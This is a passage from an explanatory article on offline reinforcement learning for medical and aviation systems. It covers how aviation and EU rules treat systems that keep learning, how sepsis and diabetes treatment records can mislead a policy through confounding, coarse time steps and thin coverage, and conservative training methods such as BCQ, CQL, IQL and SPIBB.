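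Freezing a supervised model isn't enough for the most critical functions either. Aviation engineers assign software a level according to how bad a failure could be: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor. SAE International and EUROCAE limited the use of their draft guidelines to level C and below, according to the presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EASA planned to start with the same limit for supervised learning and to accept unsupervised learning only at level D.

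A system outside EASA's guidance can still be legal, because the Concept Paper is not binding and the agency can agree on requirements for a particular project. But the developer would have to persuade EASA without an established method, which is slow and expensive. Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos of Delft University of Technology argue that existing aviation rules offer no adequate way to demonstrate that an RL system complies, and they propose their own certification requirements.

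European aviation guidance is starting to cover RL. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released the proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper, which addresses RL, and accepted comments until 12 August. The proposed rules do not yet cover RL, but Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA intends to extend them to it later. EUROCAE's analysis of what its guidelines lack for RL is planned for June 2027, and the missing guidance will still have to be written after that. These dates may slip, since in August 2025 the standards bodies were still aiming to publish ED-324 in June 2026.

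The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses a simpler distinction in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). "Learned" AI finishes training before use and then stays fixed, while "learning" AI continues to change in operation. A frozen policy from offline RL counts as learned AI, as does a frozen image classifier. This distinction makes sense if the concern is that the approved version might change. But the roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, and developers can't use it to get an aircraft system approved. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on research from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

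### European law on systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act provides for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Article 15(4) requires their developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The sepsis policy is one example, because its advice shapes its next set of training records. If the policy continued to learn, its developer would need measures to deal with this.

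Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment (the check that it meets the law's requirements) whenever someone substantially modifies it. For systems that continue to learn, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. This resembles the FDA's change control plans.

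Carvalho objects that the Act does not clearly define a substantial modification and provides much less detail than the FDA. The first objection is a little harsh, since Article 3(23) defines the term as an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. But it remains unclear how precisely a provider must describe a change in advance. An assessor would learn almost nothing from "The policy will learn from new patients." A provider would have a much better case if it stated which parameters could change, how far recommended doses could move and which tests would precede a change. Article 96 directs the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modifications.

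Developers have more time to prepare than the original Act gave them. The Council of the EU gave final approval to amendments in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Aviation follows a separate path, for which EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 to turn the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Article 15, into aviation specifications.

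Factory robots and other machines come under the Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It allows control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" but restricts what their learning may affect. The manufacturer must include in its risk assessment the hazards it can foresee from the way the machine is meant to evolve. The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. A warehouse robot could learn better ways to grip boxes, but not to take a short cut through an area where people walk.

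The rules are stricter if the learning system is itself responsible for safety, for instance by deciding when the robot should stop for a person. An independent body must then take part in the assessment. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so manufacturers can dispute whether the term covers a model that stopped learning before the machine went on sale.

### When a frozen model goes out of date

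A frozen model stays the same while the conditions around it change. A hospital may buy new monitors, doctors may start to give less fluid, or a pandemic may bring in patients unlike those in the training records. Carvalho argues that requiring devices to stay locked often makes them perform worse in situations that differ from their training data, while data that could have improved them go unused. This objection weakens the main argument for freezing, because a hospital that knows it is using the program that passed the tests still can't be sure the program would pass them today.

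Planned updates work well when conditions change slowly. With a yearly cycle and 90 days of follow-up, the oldest new records would be about 15 months old when the next version arrived, which is acceptable if treatment habits shift over several years.

It is too slow for a new infection that changes the mix of sepsis patients within weeks, and a plan can't authorise a change that nobody foresaw. The hospital would then do better to suspend the policy, or limit it to patients who resemble those in the records, until the developer has tested a new version. But someone has to notice the change first. EASA suggests that aviation authorities ask applicants how they will detect declining performance and shifts in the data after a system enters service, and hospitals could ask their suppliers the same question.

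A sepsis program that learned live would still have to wait 90 days for results, so it would not necessarily solve the problem any faster. An activity app has much more to gain from learning live because it gets feedback quickly. It may also face fewer legal obstacles, since the FDA does not regulate software as a medical device if it only encourages a healthy lifestyle.

Insulin dosing is a harder case. Blood sugar responds within hours, so a program could adapt to a patient quickly, but an overdose could also kill quickly. A manufacturer might reasonably ask the FDA to authorise small automatic adjustments within fixed dose limits if it had tested the device across the full range of settings they could produce.

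## Checking whether the records can support a policy

A developer who has ruled out live learning still has to check whether the records can replace it. Hospitals, for example, keep records to care for patients and bill for that care, not to show what a different treatment would have done. Developers can fix some of the resulting faults by processing the data differently. Other faults remain whatever the training method, and tests on the same records may not reveal them, so it makes sense to look for them before training.

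### States, actions and rewards

The equation that links neighbouring Q-values assumes that the state contains everything in the patient's past that affects what happens next. Blood pressure alone is not enough, because two patients may have the same reading at noon although one has received five litres of fluid since yesterday and the other none. Giving a litre now could harm the first and help the second. The state therefore has to include past treatment or some summary of it. Sun and Tang use a neural network that summarises the patient's whole stay up to that point.

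Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, show how to check a state definition before training. They studied loop diuretics, which remove excess fluid from the body, in 36,570 hospitalisations, and used 243 items of data per day to assign each patient to one of 60 states. They confirmed that patients moved between states and that no small group of states dominated. They also used the states to reconstruct the clinicians' policy and estimated that it would produce a death rate of 6.2% in a later year's patients, which matched the actual rate.

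Defining the actions means leaving some treatments out. Sepsis patients may also need antibiotics and ventilation, but *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) explains that researchers usually stick to fluids and vasopressors because more actions would require more data. If doctors who start vasopressors early also start antibiotics early, the program may attribute the antibiotic's benefit to the vasopressor. Information about how long a dose lasted can also be lost. Sun and Tang record the highest vasopressor dose in each step, so ten minutes at a high dose looks the same as four hours at it.

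The developer also needs to know who made each decision and why. When a dying patient moves to comfort care, doctors withdraw vasopressors because they no longer expect to save the patient. If the records don't mark that change, they show a low dose followed by death. A program trained on them may attribute the death to the dose, or copy the withdrawal in patients who could have lived.

Survival is the usual reward in sepsis research. According to *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, it is harder to get wrong than a reward based on an organ-failure score, but it makes learning less efficient because most decisions earn no reward of their own. Developers should therefore count the deaths in their records as well as the decisions. Sun and Tang had 18,377 intensive-care stays but only 1,089 deaths, and the 15% of stays they kept for the final test would have contained about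 160 deaths.

Survival also gives the same score to a patient who recovers fully and one who leaves hospital with failing kidneys. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, tried to capture the difference by having a language model rate each patient's course from 1 to 5 based on discharge summaries. In their retrospective analysis, policies trained on the ratings were associated with faster recovery from shock and more days without organ support, while mortality was similar. However, I expect these ratings to make existing practice look better than it is.

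The doctors who write discharge summaries usually belong to the team whose treatment the program is supposed to evaluate, and they already know how the treatment turned out.

Whether an outcome is recorded can also depend on the outcome itself. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, give the example of patients who skip a questionnaire because their symptoms are getting worse. Suppose 60 of 100 patients improve, and 90% of them but only half of the others return the form. The developer receives 74 forms, and 73% of them report improvement, although only 60% of all the patients improved. Wei and colleagues correct for this by using the patient's next recorded condition as a clue to the missing answer, which works only if the two are closely enough related.

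### Fitting events into time steps

Staff and monitors record data at irregular times, and most developers group the entries into equal time steps before training, which can reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. Frost and colleagues found that 43 of the 50 studies they reviewed used data processed this way.

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is normal all morning and collapses at 1 p.m., and a doctor starts a vasopressor ten minutes later. If the records are divided into four-hour windows, both events fall between noon and 4 p.m. If the developer averages the readings from that window to get the state, the average includes readings taken after the drug began to work. The program then treats a result of the decision as information the doctor had beforehand, an error called look-ahead bias. The recommended remedy is to take the state from the previous window, 8 a.m. to noon. But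 then the data appear to show that the doctor gave a vasopressor to a patient with normal blood pressure and that the pressure collapsed afterward.

Frost and colleagues measured this side effect in records of intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. They looked for glucose readings followed by a change in the infusion rate. When both fell within the same step, sorting reversed their apparent order in over 70% of cases. The problem was already common with one-hour steps and grew with longer ones. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose.

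In a test on records from 30 simulated patients with diabetes, every program trained on four-hour steps did worse than the simulated clinician who had generated the records, and up to 60% worse than programs trained on the original timings. Evaluation on the same processed records hid this failure by predicting returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the programs achieved. The simulator spaced decisions at random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient deteriorates, so the effect in a hospital could be larger or smaller.

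It is harder to say whether four hours is too long a step for sepsis. Sun and Tang trained policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same stays, and converted the actions so they could test each policy on records divided into steps of each length. The table gives the results on one-hour records for the version that kept its estimate of the clinicians' behaviour fixed during training. The scores are estimated survival percentages, and the clinicians scored 94.1.

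| Step used in training | Estimated survival | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 93.5 to 97.9 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 94.1 to 98.0 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 94.0 to 99.4 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 91.6 to 96.4 |

The four-hour policy has the highest score, but its estimate has an effective sample size of only 26 patients, about half that of the others. On four-hour records, all four policies scored between 94.4 and 94.9. Sun and Tang conclude that one- and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall. The ranking changed when a neural network was used instead to learn the clinicians' behaviour during training. Because the intervals overlap so much and the policies were not tested on live patients, the study is better evidence that step length matters than that any one length is right.

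Step length also affects which patients remain in the data. To compare the same patients at every length, Sun and Tang had to leave out records shorter than eight hours, and they warn that this may have biased the selection.

Where decisions follow a routine, developers can fit the steps to it. Lee and colleagues began each day at 6 a.m. because most ward rounds, where doctors decide on treatment, take place soon afterwards. For less regular decisions, Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the actual times. The relation between Q-values then becomes

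$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma^{\tau} Q(s',a'),$$

where $\tau$ is the time until the next decision and $r$ is the reward collected in the meantime. A dose that runs for six hours then counts as one six-hour decision.

### Measuring coverage

Coverage is how fully the records include the situations and actions a new policy would lead to. It depends on the policy as well as the records, so a million records from cautious doctors may cover a cautious policy well but an aggressive one hardly at all.

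The simplest check is to count how often each treatment was given to each kind of patient. Nambiar and colleagues used 18,923 sepsis stays, which would contain about 265,000 decisions at 14 per stay. Divided among the AI Clinician's 750 patient groups and 25 drug combinations, that is an average of 14 decisions for each combination in each group. But the most common combination, the lowest level of both treatments, made up 27.1% of decisions, while the rarest made up 1.9% and would appear fewer than seven times per group on average. Even if each of those decisions involved a different patient and one in five patients died, the margin of error on the death rate would be about 30 percentage points.

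The same researchers' diabetes records were far more lopsided. Across 1.3 million clinic visits, doctors chose "no change" 64.0% of the time and the rarest of the 13 options 0.01% of the time (about 130 visits). They also left treatment unchanged at 51.2% of visits where blood sugar was above target. To keep the program from neglecting rare treatments, Nambiar and colleagues repeated the rare cases during training. The most aggressive version made the rarest option about 776 times as frequent. Repetition gives those 130 visits more weight but adds no information about patients unlike those who made them.

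A more formal check compares the new policy with the clinicians' policy. Wei and colleagues require a finite limit $\kappa$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)} \le \kappa,$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the new policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi_b(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the clinicians chose it. If doctors gave a dose to 2% of similar patients and the new policy would always give it, the ratio is 50, so only one record in 50 shows what the policy would do. If no doctor ever gave the dose, no limit exists.

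These ratios multiply over a patient's stay. If doctors agreed with the new policy at half of all decisions, only about one patient in 262,000 would have received its choices 18 times in a row, and a database of 18,923 stays would probably contain no such patient. At 90% agreement, it would contain about 2,800. Methods that link neighbouring Q-values can combine parts of different patients' stays, so they need examples of each part but not complete matches.

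### Why careful experts leave gaps

Records of good doctors' decisions can be poor training data. Nambiar and colleagues checked four safety rules for diabetes drugs, such as not starting metformin in patients with very poor kidney function. Doctors followed the rules in 98.1% to 100% of relevant cases, so the records contain almost no examples of the harm that the rules prevent. A program has to estimate metformin's effect on a patient with failing kidneys mostly from patients with healthier kidneys, for whom the drug was safe. When the researchers trained an ordinary off-policy program on these records, its choices broke the rules in about 6% to 12% of relevant cases.

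Experts also keep patients from deteriorating. If a team always treats falling blood pressure within minutes, its records will include few patients whose pressure has been low for hours. A policy that reacts more slowly will let patients reach that condition, and the program will have few examples of how to reverse it.

*The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) points out that promising results on standard benchmarks almost always come from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. Such data combine mostly good decisions with mistakes and their consequences. Xiao and colleagues consider this method unrealistic, and a hospital couldn't add random mistakes to its treatment to improve its records. Developers have to add the missing knowledge about mistakes in other ways, such as by writing safety rules into the system.

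### When sicker patients get more treatment

Confounding can mislead a program even when both options are common. Suppose a hospital has 500 severe and 500 mild cases of a disease, and doctors give a drug mostly to the severe ones. The drug cuts the death rate from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 10% to 8% in mild ones.

| Patients | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
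| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mild | 100 | 8 (8%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 168 (33.6%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

The drug helps both groups, but the death rate is nearly twice as high among patients who received it, because most of them were severely ill to begin with.

If the hospital recorded severity, the developer can include it in the state and compare patients who were equally ill. The program then learns to give everyone the drug. In another 1,000 patients of the same kind, 240 would die, compared with 258 under the doctors' policy.

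If the hospital did not record severity, the program cannot distinguish patients by it. With 100 points for survival, it gives the drug a Q-value of 66.4 and no drug a Q-value of 82, so it withholds the drug from everyone. The developer would expect 180 deaths per 1,000 patients, but 300 would die, 42 more than under the doctors. A larger database would make the estimates more precise without correcting this error. Pessimism about rare actions wouldn't help either, because 500 patients received each option.

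The check that Lee and colleagues ran would not catch this error. Without severity, the reconstructed clinicians' policy gives half of all patients the drug, and its estimated death rate is the average of 33.6% and 18%, or 25.8%, which matches the hospital's actual rate. The check can detect that doctors' habits have changed or that the states describe those habits badly, but data that pass it may still omit the reason for the doctors' choices.

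An approximate measure of severity may not be enough. Suppose the hospital records severity but mislabels one patient in ten in each group. Among patients labelled severe, 39.1% of those given the drug die, against 37.7% of the rest. Among those labelled mild, the figures are 17.8% and 11.1%. The drug still appears harmful in both groups.

In sepsis, this problem can arise at every decision, because the patient's condition changes and doctors respond to things that may not be recorded, such as how the patient looks. The developer should ask doctors what makes them choose one dose over another and check whether the records contain that information. Written notes may fill some gaps. Where they don't, the developer can calculate how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to affect both treatment and survival to overturn the result, and ask doctors whether a factor that strong is plausible.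 Assigning treatments at random avoids the problem, where researchers can justify it.

### The price of not choosing what to observe

Even with no confounding, a program that can't choose its own actions may need vastly more data than one that can. Xiao and colleagues studied records collected under a rule fixed in advance, with no knowledge of the problem. To guarantee a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one, whatever the problem turns out to be, the number of recorded patients must be at least of the order of

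$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions, $S$ the number of states and $H$ the number of decisions per patient.

The proof builds on a problem that works like a combination lock. At each position, one action leads to the next position and all the others lead nowhere, and the reward comes only after the last position. With 25 actions and 18 positions, a person choosing at random would open the lock about once in $10^{25}$ attempts. Someone who could learn from each attempt would need at most 450, because they could try up to 25 actions at each position and keep the one that worked before moving on to the next.

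Xiao and colleagues show that even if the recorded policy is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best, getting within $\varepsilon$ can still take exponentially many records. Uneven choices increase the number further. If doctors choose the necessary action 1% of the time at some position, that position multiplies the number of records needed by 100 instead of 25.

The bound covers the worst possible problem of a given size and assumes that the program knows nothing about how states resemble each other, so it doesn't imply that a sepsis program needs $10^{25}$ patients. Small errors matter less in treating patients than in opening a combination lock, since someone who gets slightly too little fluid usually ends up in much the same condition as someone who gets the right amount. Xiao and colleagues also note that learning is tractable if either the number of states or the number of decisions stays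 fixed. And if the records cover every relevant state and action well, the data requirement no longer grows exponentially. But the result does show that, in general, more computation or a better algorithm can't be guaranteed to make up for passively collected data.

In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Zanette (2020) reached a similar conclusion under assumptions that seem much more favorable to the program. The Q-value is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, an expert chooses the best possible dataset in advance, and the program learns the exact reward and the exact probabilities of what follows for every recorded action. Even so, the amount of data needed can grow roughly as $(1/(1-\gamma))^d$. With 11 features and $\gamma = 0.99$, Zanette's formal bound exceeds a million state-action pairs, while an online learner can solve the same problem by trying 11 policies.

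The difficulty is that a recorded decision shows only how the Q-value of one situation differs from the discounted Q-value of the next. Sometimes the two nearly cancel, which leaves some of the weights unknown. In Zanette's example, the information needed to determine them lies in a tiny region of possible actions. A fixed dataset would have to cover every place where that region might be, whereas an online learner can find it from the results of its first few actions.

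This result applies to tasks with no fixed end, such as heating a building. Zanette shows that with the same exact information, the difficulty disappears when the number of decisions is limited, as in a hospital stay for sepsis with 18 decisions. In the sepsis case, the developer has more reason to worry about thin coverage and unrecorded severity.

### When to stop or collect more data

Some findings should stop a project in its current form:

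- Doctors based their choices on something important that the hospital did not record and that nobody can reconstruct. The hospital would have to start recording it, or researchers would have to randomise treatment.
- Doctors never used the treatment that the project is meant to assess in the patients concerned. More records from the same hospital won't help unless its habits change.
- Whether an outcome is missing depends on the outcome itself, and no other source can fill the gap. For survival, a death registry often can.

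Other problems justify going back for better data. If four-hour summaries have scrambled the order of events, the developer should use the original timestamps. If there are too few deaths or too few examples of an important dose, records from other hospitals may help, especially hospitals with different treatment habits. The developer then has to check that those hospitals don't also treat sicker patients, which would introduce new confounding.

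By these standards, a typical sepsis database has too little data to support a free choice among 25 combinations in 750 patient groups. The developer can also ask a narrower question, as Lee and colleagues did when they asked only whether to give a diuretic each day. With two actions and 60 states, their development data averaged nearly 1,900 patient-days per action in each state, compared with about 14 decisions in the sepsis calculation. Even then, their final policy left the decision to clinicians in 36 states, where the choice appeared to make little difference, and departed from the clinicians' usual choice in only two.

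## Training a policy that stays close to the evidence

Q-learning often fails on fixed records, even accurate ones, because it picks the action with the highest estimated value, which is often the one with the largest error.

### How errors become decisions

Suppose a program estimates the benefit of 25 drug combinations that doctors have never tried in a certain kind of patient. The true benefit of each is 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the 25 averages about 2, so a program that picks the combination with the highest estimate will overestimate its benefit by about 2 on average.

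The error also spreads to earlier decisions. Q-learning values each decision partly by the highest Q-value at the next one, so an overestimate at the last decision raises the estimates for the decision before it. Picking the highest of those estimates adds about 2 more. If this happened at all 18 decisions, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the program would overestimate the value of the first by about 33. Overestimates can be far larger with neural networks, because their errors feed back into their own training targets. *Offline reinforcement learning: how conservative algorithms can enable new applications* (Kumar and Singh, 2021) gives examples in which the estimated return reached about 10 billion while the policy's true return was negative.

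Without live feedback, nothing corrects these errors. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the problem *extrapolation error* and traced it to three causes:

- The records may contain nothing similar to the action, so the estimate can be arbitrarily wrong.
- They may contain too few examples to show what usually follows. If one patient received a dose and survived, the data suggest that everyone would.
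- Training reduces the average error over the records, so a network can be inaccurate in situations that are rare there but common under the new policy.

In one experiment, two copies of the same algorithm learned to control a simulated hopping robot from the same data. One copy chose the robot's actions, and the other only learned from the results. The second did much worse in every trial. When the researchers instead trained the algorithm on an expert's records, it soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, and it failed to learn the task.

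Similarly, ordinary deep Q-learning agreed with the doctors at only 1.5% of visits in the diabetes records of Nambiar and colleagues. When blood sugar was above target, it recommended stronger treatment at 97.5% of visits, compared with 40.3% for the doctors.

### Copying the clinicians

The simplest remedy is to avoid estimating values at all. Behavioural cloning trains a policy $\pi$ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

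$$\max_\pi \sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $D$ is the set of records. Cloning can improve on the people it copies. If each doctor gives the right dose 70% of the time and they make different mistakes, a program that always gives the most common dose will always be right. But cloning ignores outcomes, so it also copies any mistake that most doctors make. Developers should use it as the baseline that more complicated methods have to beat.

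### Choosing among familiar actions

*Batch-constrained Q-learning* (BCQ), which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced, uses outcomes but considers only actions that appear in the records. In its simplest form, it updates each estimate by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, (s',a') \in D} Q(s',a')\Big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the update. The only change from ordinary Q-learning is the condition under the maximum, which excludes any action that nobody took in state $s'$.

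Fujimoto and colleagues proved that if every action has a fixed result, this method does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded starting point. Medicine doesn't meet that condition, since two similar patients can respond differently to the same dose. One patient who survived by luck could make an unusual dose look perfect. Practical versions therefore require an action to appear more than once in the data. Lee and colleagues used BCQ in their diuretic study to exclude actions that clinicians were unlikely to choose. A strict threshold excludes treatments that worked only by luck, but also good treatments that few doctors use.

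For continuous actions, such as how far to turn a robot's joint, BCQ trains a second network to propose actions like those in the records. BCQ may adjust each proposal slightly before picking the one with the highest Q-value. The method is close to cloning when it uses one proposal and no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning with many proposals and large adjustments.

In Fujimoto and colleagues' tests, BCQ did much better than an expert whose actions they had made random 30% of the time. Cloning did better than BCQ when the records came from an expert without added noise. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reported that when all the data came from a single behaviour policy, the offline methods of the time failed to outperform that policy.

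### Lowering the value of unfamiliar actions

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) allows every action but lowers the estimates of those with little support. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty to the usual training objective:

$$\min_Q\; \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\, a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

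The first term lowers the Q-values of actions drawn from $\mu$, a distribution that favours actions with high current Q-values. The second raises the Q-values of recorded actions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of both terms. The last term is ordinary Q-learning, which moves each Q-value towards its target $y$, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

If the program stores a separate value for each state and action, the result of one update is

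$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)} - 1\right),$$

where $\pi_b$ is the clinicians' policy. This formula requires every action to appear in the records, since otherwise it would divide by zero.

To apply it to the 25 combinations, suppose that doctors gave a standard combination to 52% of patients and each of the other 24 to 2%. All are still worth 0. The program has estimated the standard one correctly but overestimates one of the rare ones at 2. At the start of training all Q-values are equal, so $\mu$ gives each combination a probability of 4%. With $\alpha = 2$, the overrated combination's Q-value falls by $2 \times (0.04/0.02 - 1) = 2$, to 0. The standard one's rises by $2 \times (1 - 0.04/0.52)$, to about 1.85. Ordinary Q-learning would give every patient the overrated combination, while CQL chooses the standard one. In later updates, $\mu$ gives more weight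 to combinations whose Q-values are still high, which pushes the overrated one down further.

The standard combination now has a Q-value of 1.85 although it is worth 0, so doctors shouldn't read CQL's individual Q-values as predictions of survival. But Kumar and colleagues prove that the estimated value of the policy as a whole is too low, provided $\alpha$ is large enough. In one simulated task, CQL's estimate was about 7 points below the true return. A common alternative, which trains 20 Q-functions and uses the lowest estimate, was still about 885,000 points too high.

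However, CQL would penalise the rare combination just as much if it really were better. The penalty also depends on how often doctors chose a treatment relative to others, regardless of how many patients received it. A treatment given in 2% of cases has 20 examples in a database of 1,000 cases and 20,000 in a database of one million, but the penalty is the same unless the developer lowers $\alpha$, which Kumar and colleagues' theory allows as the data grow.

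In the diabetes study, CQL with a large $\alpha$ of 1 agreed with the doctors at 62.5% of visits and broke each of the four drug-safety rules in at most 1.3% of relevant cases, far less often than ordinary Q-learning. But it strengthened treatment at only 37.8% of visits with high blood sugar, slightly less often than the doctors, who were arguably already too slow to act. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it strengthened treatment at 57.5% of these visits and still broke each rule in at most 1.6% of relevant cases. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found a related weakness in simulated walking tasks, where CQL did worse as the share of random data rose. A likely reason is that random data make the expert's actions rarer, which increases the penalty on them.

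### Learning only from recorded actions

*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL) avoids asking what an unrecorded action would be worth. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replaced the maximum over all actions with an estimate of how good the better recorded actions are. They call this estimate $V(s)$ and fit it by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbb{1}\{Q(s,a) < V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big].$$

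$\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. At $\tau = 0.5$, $V(s)$ is the average value of the recorded actions. At $\tau = 0.9$, actions valued above $V(s)$ count nine times as much as those valued below it, which pulls $V(s)$ towards the value of the best recorded action.

Suppose 80% of similar patients received a treatment with a Q-value of 70 and 20% received one with a Q-value of 80, for an average of 72. IQL gives about 73.7 at $\tau = 0.7$ and 76.9 at $\tau = 0.9$, and it approaches 80 as $\tau$ approaches 1. If only 2% had received the better treatment, $\tau = 0.9$ would give about 71.6. IQL can therefore give little weight to a good treatment that few patients received.

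The program then updates Q-values with the target $r + \gamma V(s')$. It averages over what happened to patients after each action and favours higher values only when comparing actions. If it also favoured the better outcomes of a single action, a dose could look good because one patient who received it was lucky.

Finally, IQL trains a policy by cloning, but weights each recorded action by $\exp\{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))\}$. In the 80/20 example, $\beta = 0.1$ would raise the better treatment's share from 20% to about 40%, and $\beta = 0.3$ to about 83%.

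IQL is simple and fast, but the developer has to choose $\tau$ and $\beta$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes $\tau = 0.7$ as a balance between using the best recorded actions and avoiding being misled by noise. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.7 for simulated walking and 0.9 for mazes. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) identified five choices that each reduced IQL's total benchmark score by 14% to 17%, including a high $\tau$, a different learning rate and not rescaling the rewards.

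### Falling back on the clinicians

*Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB) uses a count to decide when to trust the data. In the method of Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, the developer sets a minimum number of examples, $N_\wedge$. Wherever an action has fewer, the new policy copies the behaviour policy:

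$$\pi(a\mid s) = \pi_b(a\mid s) \quad \text{if } N(s,a) < N_\wedge.$$

Suppose 300 similar patients received treatments A, B, C and D in shares of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, and the minimum is 50 examples. C and D have only 30 and 15, so they keep their shares. The program may divide the remaining 85% between A and B, and it gives all of it to B if B looks better.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's true performance is no more than $\zeta$ below the behaviour policy's, where

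$$\zeta = \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{32\,L}{N_\wedge}} - G, \qquad L = |S|\ln 2 + \ln\frac{2\,|A|\,|S|}{\delta}.$$

$V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, $G$ is the improvement the records appear to show, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The guarantee assumes that both numbers are finite, that the states contain everything relevant, and that the developer knows the behaviour policy, which a hospital can only estimate.

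For 750 patient groups, 25 combinations, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a maximum return of 100, the minimum number of examples per action would have to be nearly 70 billion to reduce the first term to five points with 95% confidence. The experiments in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), which extends the method, used a minimum of 10. The formula gives no useful guarantee at that setting, although the rule may still work well. Laroche and colleagues report that SPIBB beat earlier methods on randomly generated problems in both average performance and safety.

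In the example, a program trained with SPIBB would also keep giving C to a random 10% of patients, even if C looked harmful. A looser version can drop such treatments and did better in most of the experiments, but it loses the guarantee. The doctors presumably had reasons for choosing the patients who got C, and a random choice doesn't take those reasons into account, so a hospital would do better to leave these decisions to the doctor.

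### What pessimism can promise

BCQ, CQL and SPIBB all reflect a principle called pessimism, which is to give less credit to actions that the data support poorly. A short argument shows why this helps. Suppose the developer has an estimate $\hat V(\pi)$ of every policy's value and a margin $b(\pi)$ large enough to contain the error. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest value after subtracting the margin, and let $\pi^*$ be any good policy. Then

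$$V(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat V(\hat\pi) - b(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat V(\pi^*) - b(\pi^*) \;\ge\; V(\pi^*) - 2b(\pi^*).$$

The first and last steps hold because each estimate is within its margin of the truth, and the middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest lowered estimate.

The chosen policy can therefore fall short of the good one by at most twice the good policy's margin of error, however poorly the records cover other policies. Suppose a good policy would save 80% of patients and the records determine its value to within 3 points, but the margins for other policies are as wide as 30 points. A pessimistic program is guaranteed to choose a policy that saves at least 74%. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate would guarantee only 47%.

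*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) helped develop this idea for reinforcement learning. The records need to include enough examples of the states and actions that one good policy would produce. The margin by which the trained policy may fall short of that good policy then shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of records, so four times as much data halves it.

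This is consistent with the result of Xiao and colleagues that passive data collection can require exponentially many records, because in their worst cases the records hardly cover any good policy. Developers usually can't tell from the records whether a much better treatment lies outside them. If the records cover only what doctors usually do, pessimism guarantees a policy about as good as theirs. That guarantee also requires valid margins, which can be far too narrow if the records omit how sick patients were, as in the earlier example of a drug that doctors gave mostly to sicker patients.

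### When offline RL beats copying

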